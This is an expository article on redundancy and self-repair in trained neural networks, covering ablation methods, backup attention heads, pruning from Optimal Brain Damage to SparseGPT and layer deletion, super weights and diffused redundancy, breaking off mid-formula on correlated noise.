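# Redundancy and self-repair inside trained neural networks

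## What counts as redundancy and self-repair in a trained network

Redundancy in a neural network means that two or more of its parts carry the same information or can do the same job on the same input. Self-repair is a change in later parts of the network that offsets the loss of an earlier one. For example, given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 small favours "Mary" as the next word. It does this partly through three components that copy the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling all three moved the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from its usual 2.57, because eight other components compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar response to the loss of a whole attention layer in a larger model.

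Such results make networks harder to study, because if a researcher switches off a part and performance barely changes, the part may have been idle or something else may have compensated for it. They also raise the question of whether training leaves spare capacity, as natural selection seems to do in organisms, and if so, why. Spare capacity here means weights, neurons or layers whose removal causes no measurable drop in performance on a stated set of tests.

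### From weights to a prediction

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values of them. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicted, is −log p at each position in the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Lowering the average loss raises the likelihood of the training text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the objective this way in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

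The usual search method is gradient descent. At each step a program works out, for every weight w, the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight, and moves the weight a little way downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. After training, the weights stay fixed. A single run of the model on an input is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it produces, which differ from input to input, are called activations.

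The language models in this literature are transformers. In a transformer, each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. A typical layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of neurons. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. Because components only add to the stream, an early head's contribution stays there unless a later component adds something that cancels it. This cancelling is called erasure.

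After the last layer, a normalization step divides the stream by a measure of its own size, σ. In a common version σ is the square root of the average squared entry. A final matrix then converts the result into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Write e for the starting vector, C₁ to Cₙ for the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, and u for the direction that the final matrix assigns to one particular token (with the normalization's learned scaling folded in, and constant terms left out). The logit of that token is then

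logit = (u·e + u·C₁ + u·C₂ + … + u·Cₙ) / σ

So the score splits into one contribution per component, and we can ask how much of the answer came from a given head. But the sum doesn't show how the components affect each other. Each later component takes the stream as its input, so a change in C₁ can alter every term after it, and σ as well.

### Ways of switching a component off

Ablation replaces the output of one component during a forward pass and leaves all the weights alone. (Pruning, by contrast, permanently deletes weights, neurons, heads or layers.) Something has to go in the place of the missing output, and there are three common choices, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out formally. If A(x) is the component's output on input x:

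- Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over many inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), the component's own output on a different, unrelated input x′.

Papers differ slightly in how they use these names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the third name for replacements from a paired input that differs in the detail under study, which Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation.

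Replacing a component's output deletes the component's information about the input x, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It may also insert false information, so that later layers treat the input as if it were another one, or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing and found that it is large. They compared the standard methods with an "optimal" ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least damage, on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Because a constant carries no information about the input, the extra damage from the other methods can't come from deletion.

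The choice also changes what the experiment removes. A head's output has an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Even so, in the image-recognition networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages.

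The final normalization step can also mislead measurements of self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and looked at the tokens where that head contributed most. The final σ shrank on about 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. A smaller σ enlarges every surviving contribution, so a positive logit recovers somewhat even though no head or MLP has done anything new. Both their study and the Hydra study rely mainly on resample ablation, which has the advantage of inserting outputs that the component really produces. The results can be noisy, however, because any one replacement may happen to suit or mislead the later layers. McGrath and colleagues therefore averaged the effects of replacements from 15 other prompts, whereas mean ablation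 inserts a single averaged output that the component may never produce.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of true and false statements to place a component's signal on a scale where +1 is its normal value, 0 means it carries no true-or-false signal, and −1 is its value on the opposite statement. Zero and mean ablation move the component to different points on this scale from one prompt to the next, so two experimenters who both report ablating a neuron may have removed quite different amounts of its signal.

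### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The direct effect of a component is what it adds to a logit through its own output, with all other components held fixed. In the notation above it is u·Cᵢ/σ, with σ kept at its value from the undamaged run. The total effect is the change in the logit when the researcher ablates the component and lets everything downstream respond:

total effect = Δlogit = logit (ablated run) − logit (clean run)

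Suppose that a head has a positive direct effect. Ablating it ought to cost at least that much, and probably more, since later components also lose whatever they were getting from it. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse in most of the cases they measured. Rushing and Nanda turned the discrepancy into a measure:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect.

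In their worked example, a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with an unrelated one that contributes roughly nothing to that token, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing downstream reacted, the logit would fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the lost contribution. This 0.3 is the sum of the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, plus the effect of the shift in σ.

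If the logit had instead fallen by 0.7, the same formula would give −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda interpret as downstream breakage, meaning that later components depended on the head and did worse without it. If the logit had risen by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head originally contributed. Such overcorrection does occur on individual tokens.

The measure covers only direct effects, so it reveals little about a head whose only function is to prepare information for later heads. Expressing self-repair as a percentage is also risky, because most heads contribute almost nothing to most tokens, and dividing by a number near zero gives absurd values. Rushing and Nanda mostly report averages over the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect is highest.

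### Removable, duplicated and compensating parts

A part of a network can be removable even when no other part does the same job. For example, a neuron might be active only on Finnish text and have no duplicate. Deleting it would not change the results of an English test, so it counts as spare capacity on that test, but a Finnish test would show worse performance.

Duplication is easiest to see in a toy transformer from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Two heads output x and y, each equal to 1, and the model computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 with both heads present or with one set to zero, and it drops to 0 only when both are set to zero, so the model acts as an OR gate. Nothing adapts when one head is removed, since the other's output doesn't change. Ablating the heads one at a time would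 make each look useless, and the paper's search algorithm discarded the first head it tried and kept the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that methods that look for important connections by corrupting them cannot fully recover an OR gate.

If removing a group does more than removing any single member, that does not prove the members duplicate one another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about images, in which some heads push towards an answer from prior knowledge. Qwen-VL 7B had 21 such heads, and 85.5% of the answers that flipped when all of them were removed could not be flipped by removing any one. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Yet removing single heads still cut the answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Each head contributed part of the margin, and an answer flips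 only when enough of those contributions are removed. Under the definition used here, that is shared work, which need not involve two heads doing the same job.

A compensating part changes its output when another part disappears, whereas the second input of an OR gate does not. In the Mary-and-John case, the eight compensating components are backup heads, which are attention heads that contribute little to the task until the heads that normally do it are removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results in every measurement made on one component at a time in the intact model, and differ only once the primary heads are gone. When they removed the primaries and backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects, although an OR gate would also produce an excess of that kind. They also removed the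 primaries while freezing the heads their method had identified as backups at their intact-model outputs. The margin for the right name fell sharply, which would not happen in an OR gate, so the change in those heads' output had been helping to preserve the margin.

Even when ablating one part of a network really changes a later part's output, the later part may not have taken over the earlier part's job. McGrath and colleagues show this with two formulas. In both, y = x + f, where x is the earlier part's output, normally equal to the input u, and f is the later part's output. In the first version, f = −x, so the later part always cancels the earlier one and y is 0. When x is set to zero, there is nothing left to cancel, and y is still 0. In the second, f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is missing, so y stays at u. Ablating x has no total effect in either version, though x had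 a direct effect of u, but only the second version resembles a backup. Ahmad and colleagues think much of what is called self-repair is closer to the first version, where ablation stops a cancellation that was already happening.

Self-repair, as the term is used here, happens within one forward pass, with every weight unchanged. This excludes recovery through further training. Engineers who prune a network often train it for a while afterwards and get much of its accuracy back, but that training changes the weights. The recovery is evidence that the remaining parts could learn the job, but it doesn't show whether they could do it beforehand. Further training can also change how much self-repair occurs. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) on sentences of the Mary-and-John type steadily increased the self-repair of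 one name-copying head, up to a point where the behaviour shifted abruptly.

### Why robustness to ablation is a puzzle

McGrath and colleagues observe that self-repair protects a language model against damage that never occurs in use, such as the removal of an attention layer, and so "appears to be a waste of parameters". Biologists face a similar puzzle with genes whose deletion leaves an organism apparently healthy.

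The loss does not directly reward backup components, because it depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. If two sets of weights give identical probabilities on all the training text, their losses are equal, even if only one has a backup for some head. Training recipes often include more than the loss. The best-known addition is dropout, which sets a random fraction of activations to zero at each step and might plausibly favour backups. However, the model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout and still compensated.

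McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break a component by accident, and that a network that can tolerate such breakage would do better during training, even if the tolerance is useless afterwards. Rushing and Nanda, who first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally, lean towards a less purposeful explanation. They traced perhaps 30% of the effect to the normalization step, where it results from dividing by a smaller number. The rest could also be a by-product of mechanisms that nobody has yet identified.

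## How much of a trained network can be removed

Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and faster, and in doing so they have measured spare capacity far more widely than anyone studying single components. They score each weight, head or layer of a trained network by estimating how much removing it would reduce performance, then delete the lowest-scoring parts and test what remains. Many methods then retrain the remaining weights for a while before repeating the cycle.

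How much of a trained network can be removed therefore depends on the score, how demanding the test is, and whether the network was retrained before testing.

### Scoring a single weight

The most direct way to score a weight is to delete it, measure the loss, put it back and move on to the next. This takes far too long for a network of any size. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, instead estimated the cost of each deletion from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If each weight uᵢ moves by a small amount δuᵢ, the loss E changes by

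δE = Σ gᵢ·δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ·δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ·δuᵢ·δuⱼ + higher-order terms

where the third sum runs over pairs of different weights. This is a Taylor expansion. Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight moves. The cross terms hᵢⱼ capture how the effect of moving one weight depends on another.

Le Cun and his co-authors then simplified. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where every slope gᵢ is zero. They dropped the higher-order terms, and they also dropped the cross terms, which amounts to assuming that the damage from several deletions is the sum of the separate damages. Deleting a weight moves it from uᵢ to 0, so δuᵢ = −uᵢ, and what is left is a score for each weight:

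sᵢ = ½ · hᵢᵢ · uᵢ²

Suppose weight A is 0.1 and the second derivative of the loss with respect to it is 100, while weight B is 1 and has a second derivative of 0.2. Deleting A raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, and deleting B raises it by ½ × 0.2 × 1² = 0.1. Pruning the smallest weight first would therefore remove A and raise the loss five times as much as removing B. This can happen because the second derivative grows with the square of the activation that the weight multiplies, so a small weight on a large activation can matter more than a large weight on a small activation.

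Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting parameters by score raised the loss much less than deleting them by size, and deleting them at random raised it too much to plot on the same scale. The predicted increase in loss matched the actual increase up to about 800 deletions (roughly 30% of the parameters), after which the terms the score neglects began to matter. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters and keep almost the same error on the training and test examples.

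Duplication between weights would show up in the neglected cross terms. Suppose a toy network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, with loss E = ½(u₁ + u₂ − 1)², and training ends at u₁ = u₂ = ½. Every second derivative is 1, so each weight has a score of ⅛, and adding the scores gives a predicted loss increase of ¼ for deleting both. The actual increase is ½. If we instead delete only u₁ and then move u₂ from ½ to 1, the loss returns to zero. Hassibi and Stork built a pruning method on this kind of adjustment. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, they criticised the assumption that cross terms vanish and asked how the remaining weights should change when one is removed.

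### Smaller networks, heads and lottery tickets

Pruning the smallest weights remained popular because it takes very little computation. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) alternated it with retraining and removed around nine-tenths of the weights of well-known image classifiers without losing accuracy. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) deleted attention heads from trained transformers without retraining. They could remove many heads with little effect, and in some layers a single head was enough.

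An attention head may be removable because it does very little, even if no other head duplicates it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads by how much of their attention goes to the marker that opens every text. Removing high-scoring heads left accuracy near its original level, while removing low-scoring ones had more variable effects and sometimes reduced it. A head that attends mainly to this marker brings in little information from the rest of the text, though its attention pattern alone doesn't prove that it does very little.

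Frankle and Carbin (2019) asked whether the deleted weights had been necessary for learning. They trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained again. The smaller network often matched the full network's accuracy, even at less than a fifth of its size. It did worse when it started from new random values. They called these subnetworks winning tickets because they viewed a large network as starting with many lottery tickets, among which training finds a winner.

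The lottery-ticket experiment shows that a small set of weights with lucky starting values can learn the task. It doesn't show that the trained network contained two copies of anything, since the small network went through its own full training run. For large pretrained transformers, the procedure may not be worth the effort. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites work by Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) in which deleting the smallest 30–50% of weights, with no retraining, did as well as lottery-ticket methods.

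### Half the weights in one pass

Retraining a model with more than a hundred billion weights is very expensive, so researchers looked for ways to prune such models in one pass. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, did it one layer at a time. They ran sample text through the model and recorded the inputs X to each weight matrix W. They then looked for a matrix Ŵ with many zeros that gave nearly the same outputs, making the squared difference between WX and ŴX as small as they could. Each time they deleted a weight, they adjusted some of the surviving weights in the same row to make up for it, using Hassibi and Stork's formula. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, deleting weight w_m costs

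ε_m = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

When H has no cross terms this is the Optimal Brain Damage score again, apart from a constant factor.

On OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, the largest openly available language models at the time, the method removed 50–60% of the weights with little increase in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). That is more than 100 billion weights. Pruning each model took under four and a half hours. Deleting the smallest weights preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only until 10% were gone, and the model collapsed beyond 30%. When the same fraction of weights was removed, larger models degraded less than smaller ones.

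This result shows that a network with half as many weights exists close to the original one. It doesn't by itself show that half of the original weights were spare, because the remaining weights changed. However, Wanda, a later method that leaves the remaining weights unchanged, also works well on many models. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), both methods kept perplexity close to the original for most of the models tested. One exception was Falcon 7B, whose perplexity rose from 19.93 to 85.68 under Wanda and also rose under the other methods.

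In *RED*, Yvinec, Cord and colleagues (2021) compared neurons in image classifiers to find duplicates. Two neurons practically never have exactly equal weights, since a weight can be any real number. But the weights in a layer tend to cluster around a few common values. When Yvinec and colleagues rounded each weight to the common value for its cluster, many neurons became identical. They could then keep one neuron from each identical set and give it the sum of the set's outgoing weights, without changing the rounded network's output.

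Rounding did little harm. In one ResNet-56 trained on small photographs, it changed the output scores by 0.75 on average, while the average gap between the best and second-best class was 10.43. So these networks do contain near-duplicates, although the rounding itself created some of the sameness. The summing step also matters because a duplicated part may not be removable on its own. If two identical neurons each supply half of a signal, deleting one without adjusting the other halves the signal, so both could appear essential in an ablation test.

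### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Layers are a natural thing to delete from a transformer, because each one only adds to the residual stream. If a layer adds little, the next layer receives almost the same input without it. (Networks without these additive connections are another matter.)

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned this into a score:

block influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output

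Each layer's score is one minus the cosine similarity between the stream before and after it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores close to zero. Men and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring layers without retraining. After they removed about a quarter of the parameters from Meta's Llama-2-13B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25, fell from 55.00 to 54.69. The paper's introduction gives 52.2 for what appears to be the same experiment, which is also a small loss.

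Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of consecutive layers from seven models with between 2.7 and 70 billion weights. For each block size, they measured the angle between the residual stream entering and leaving each block, and deleted the block with the smallest angle. They then "healed" the model by training it briefly on ordinary web text. MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat as they deleted larger blocks, then fell suddenly to the level of random guessing. This happened when they had removed 45–55% of layers in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen family. The larger models tolerated more deletion. One explanation that Gromov and colleagues offer is that the smaller models had more training for their size and so had fewer redundant weights.

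Both groups found that most of the removable layers lie in the later part of the network, but that the last layer is important. Men and colleagues found that deleting the whole last layer of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.35, and deleting only its attention heads raised it to 7.65. A layer that seems indispensable can therefore contain a large part that can be removed with little effect.

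Lad and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in language models. Without retraining, the models kept between 72% and 95% of their accuracy at picking the most likely next token, and changes to the middle layers did the least damage. Tolerance to swapping shows that neighbouring layers depend on each other only weakly, but they may still do quite different things. If one layer adds f(x) to the residual stream x, the next adds g(x), and neither needs the other's output, then the total is x + f(x) + g(x) in either order, even if f looks up facts and g corrects grammar.

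Which layers can be removed also depends on what the engineer is trying to preserve. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that changing the objective used to select layers can substantially change which ones look redundant in Llama and Qwen models.

### Damage that the usual tests miss

In 1990, Le Cun and his co-authors reported removing the second-to-last layer of an earlier digit-recognition network. Its squared error rose tenfold on the training examples and by half on new examples, yet it classified slightly more of the new digits correctly. Its outputs were much further from their targets, but the output for the correct digit was still usually the highest.

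In multiple-choice tests, the tester usually compares the scores a language model gives to a few fixed answers and takes the highest, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Results from Men and colleagues show how much damage this can hide. Their tests included XSum, which asks for a short summary of a news article.

| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU before → after | XSum before → after |
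|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 45.39 → 43.96 | 19.40 → 0.67 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 53.87 → 45.77 | 20.82 → 0.04 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.6% | 55.00 → 54.69 | 23.45 → 17.59 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 59.50 → 52.11 | 25.02 → 15.14 |

After pruning, Llama-2-7B kept nearly all of its MMLU score but almost completely lost the ability to summarize. The two 13B models lost less, with one losing a quarter of its summarization score and the other two-fifths. Llama-2-7B also fell from 41.66 to 24.68 on a test of Chinese idioms. Averages over many tests can also hide such losses, since the pruned Llama-2-7B still retained 86% of its average score.

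Gromov and colleagues found a similar split. Deleting any number of layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Even after healing, the loss on ordinary text rose steadily as they removed more layers, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed, so the deeper layers had been contributing something.

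They considered two explanations, that the deeper layers serve reasoning, or that damage builds up when a model writes many tokens before answering. To distinguish them, they tested the pruned models on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its working. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, which they took as early evidence for the reasoning explanation. This isn't strong evidence, because the undamaged model scored only about 43% on this version, against 69% on the ordinary one, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

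More recent work suggests that the length of a model's reasoning also matters. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models trained to reason at length. Such models normally do better on hard questions when allowed to reason for longer. Wang and colleagues deleted or merged one to three layers, using three methods, then allowed the models between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning on mathematics and science problems. With two or three layers gone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply and hardly improved with longer reasoning. Its accuracy on MMLU declined only gradually as it lost layers. Losing one layer badly harmed s1.1-7B. The paper gives conflicting accounts of Qwen3-8B with one layer missing. The introduction describes a collapse on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, while the results section says the model largely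 kept its gains from longer reasoning.

The pruned models often got stuck. A model would start a problem correctly, then repeat the same deduction until it reached the length limit. After ShortGPT removed one layer, the share of s1.1-7B's answers that repeated a passage at least ten times rose from 0.3 to 0.83. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.1 to 0.4 with one layer removed and to 1.0 with two. Merging layers in Qwen3-8B instead of deleting them caused no such rise. When Wang and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, almost every one mattered for AIME24. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the estimates for individual layers must be rough, but the pattern is very different from the long flat stretch on MMLU.

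Rare knowledge is harder still to test for. Suppose a part of a network matters for one input in 10,000, and a test has 2,376 questions drawn at random from the same kinds of input. The chance that none of the questions depends on that part is (1 − 1/10,000)²³⁷⁶, or about 79%. If one question depends on it, deleting the part changes the score by 0.04 percentage points, which is too little to notice. A network could hold thousands of such parts. Each would seem unnecessary on this test, but deleting all of them together might remove most of what the model knows about obscure subjects.

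### What retraining can rebuild

In the toy network with two weights, deleting one weight caused damage, and raising the other from ½ to 1 undid it. Something similar happens in large models.

Gromov and colleagues compared their angle-based method with a cruder one that deletes the deepest layers except the last. When they tested Llama-2-70B immediately after using the cruder method, its MMLU score fell rapidly to near the level of guessing. After retraining ("healing"), it scored about as well as it did with the angle-based method. Whether the deleted layers appear essential therefore depends on whether the model is retrained before testing.

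They argue that healing repairs the join between the layers on either side of the gap and doesn't teach the model new facts. The amount of training supports this. Healing used at most 328 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the more than 2 trillion used in Llama 2's original training. It seems unlikely that so little general web text could reteach the facts that MMLU asks about, so the knowledge had presumably survived in the earlier layers. But the surviving layers couldn't pass it across the gap until healing trained them to. We can conclude that the deleted layers didn't hold the only record of those facts, but not that some other part of the network already did those layers' work.

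We learn even less about the original model when the pruned network is retrained for a new purpose. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), researchers cut layers from language models and then trained the remaining layers to turn texts into vectors for comparison. The final training loss rose very little until they had cut 30–40% of the layers. This shows how large a network the new task needs, but the deleted layers may have been important for the original task of predicting text.

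Retraining can also remove the signs of damage without repairing it. Wang and colleagues trained their pruned models on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions. Word-for-word repetition almost disappeared, but accuracy stayed well below that of the intact models, and for Qwen3-8B the gap widened as the reasoning grew longer. The retrained models still went over the same ideas in different words, or followed a mistaken line of reasoning to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on a much larger scale might restore the lost ability.

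### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Deleting even one weight can severely damage a network. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the models they examined had no more than three of these "super weights", and none had more than six.

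A super weight is one entry in the matrix that converts an MLP's neuron activations into its output, usually in an early layer in the models studied. It multiplies an unusually large activation from one neuron, which puts an enormous value into one coordinate of the residual stream. Because later layers only add to the stream, that value persists through the rest of the network, with the same size and in the same position whatever the prompt. Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for a spike in the matrix's inputs and a matching spike in its outputs. As in the two-weight example, a weight's size would have been a poor guide, since some weights that can be removed harmlessly are larger.

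Without its super weight, Llama-7B assigns more probability to very common tokens, about twice the normal amount for "the" and ten times for commas. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous value while leaving the super weight at zero recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The value hardly varies with the prompt, so it can't carry much information about the text. Later layers seem to depend on it as a fixed reference, and no other part of the network replaces it.

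Half of a model's weights can be removed if that half is chosen carefully. A random half of Llama-7B's weights has an even chance of including the one weight whose removal wrecks the model.

It is unclear how general super weights are. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the relevant matrices, and perplexity barely changed. They conclude that super weights aren't universal. However, they chose those weights by size and did not look for spikes, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing most of the largest weights is harmless. The five negative results show that size doesn't identify super weights, but not whether those models have any.

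Their experiment also shows that a multiple-choice test can miss severe damage to a model. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B, an open research model, raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, so it could no longer predict text. It still scored 60.5% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, down from 73.3%.

In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the company Ceramic's blog, Wesel (2025) searched for super weights in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Every model tested had spikes that pointed to candidate weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when they were zeroed. It still scored above chance on a 570-question sample of MMLU. Its three super weights were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts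 Large Language Models* had already identified as critical.

Most training recipes for mixture-of-experts models penalize the router for overusing any one expert, and Wesel suggests that this spreads the work across experts and prevents super weights from forming. Qwen3's recipe balances the load over larger batches of text, which lets individual experts specialize more. Testing this would mean training large models both ways, which Wesel judged too expensive.

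## How the same information is spread over many neurons

Pruning shows that a network can work without many of its neurons, but not whether the remaining neurons hold the same information as the deleted ones. Researchers can test this by leaving the network intact and measuring how much information they can read from part of a layer.

### The random-subset test

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) recorded the activations in the last layer before the output of image-recognition networks. They trained a linear probe on a random subset of that layer's neurons and compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the whole layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probes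 are trained.

Choosing the neurons at random makes the test demanding. If only one neuron carried some piece of information about the image, a random fifth of the layer would miss it four times out of five. Small random subsets can do consistently well only if many neurons carry the information.

The study covered 30 networks. One was ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Its last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a probe trained on a random 20% of them came within 5% of the accuracy of the full-layer probe. Nanda and colleagues define the degree of diffused redundancy as

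DR = 1 − f/N

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number of random neurons that reaches, on average, a chosen fraction of the full layer's accuracy. With that fraction set at 90%, these shares of the layer could be left out:

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
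| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

Different random subsets of neurons of the same size gave very similar accuracies, so the paper calls the redundancy diffused. The effect is weaker on CIFAR100 and Flowers, perhaps because they have more classes. ResNet50 needs about 200 neurons for CIFAR10 but about 1,600 for Flowers. Small subsets also did well on ImageNet itself and on Places365, a large set of scene photographs, so the result isn't confined to easy tasks. But dropping neurons reduced accuracy mostly on a few classes.

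Random subsets work partly because the layer's activity varies mainly along a limited number of directions. Nanda and colleagues compared k random neurons with the top k principal components, which are the k directions that capture the most variation. Once k exceeded about a fifth of the layer, the random neurons did almost as well.

Networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet or trained to resist deliberately misleading images had more diffused redundancy, but the amount of dropout made almost no difference. Narrower layers had less diffused redundancy. In a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in this layer, a probe needed about 90% of them to come close to the full layer's accuracy.

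Each probe is trained from scratch on its own subset of neurons, so the test shows that a new classifier can extract the information from that subset. The network's own output weights were trained with the whole layer and might do much worse with the same neurons.

### Redundant codes and merely distributed ones

Information can be spread over many neurons without being redundant. In a parity code, for example, the message is 1 if an odd number of neurons are on and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three neurons, each on or off, and all eight patterns are equally likely. If the first neuron is on and the second is off, the message is equally likely to be 1 (if the third is off) or 0 (if it is on). Any two neurons alone give no information about the message, so losing any one neuron destroys the message.

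In a repetition code, by contrast, all three neurons are on when the message is 1 and off when it is 0. Only this code is redundant, because we can read the whole message from any one neuron even if the other two are lost.

Many distributed codes fall between the two. If 100 neurons each hold a different hundredth of a message, a random 20 of them hold a fifth of it. How accuracy changes as the subset grows therefore helps distinguish these codes. With repetition, accuracy rises quickly and then levels off. With separate pieces it climbs steadily, and with a parity code it stays at chance until the last neuron is included. A linear probe can't compute parity even from all the neurons, so detecting a parity code takes a more flexible classifier. ResNet50 looks redundant on CIFAR10, but on Flowers, where 90% of the accuracy takes 80% of the neurons, it looks more like a code made of separate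 pieces.

### Why noisy copies can lower the loss

Having several copies of the same information can improve a network's predictions when each copy is slightly unreliable. Suppose that a useful feature of the input has the value s, and that neuron i outputs s + εᵢ, where εᵢ is an error with average zero and variance σ². This error, or noise, is the part of the neuron's response that is unrelated to the feature. It varies from one input to the next, although a trained network usually gives the same output each time it sees the same input.

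If the next layer averages n such neurons, it receives

s + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)/n

When the errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

variance of the average = σ²/n

With σ² = 1, the average squared error is 1 for one neuron, 0.25 for four and 0.01 for a hundred. If the loss is the squared error, it falls by the same amounts, so gradient descent can favor copies even if nothing ever damages the network. Any one of the hundred copies would also look removable, because averaging the other 99 would raise the error only from 0.01 to about 0.0101.

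The gain depends on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

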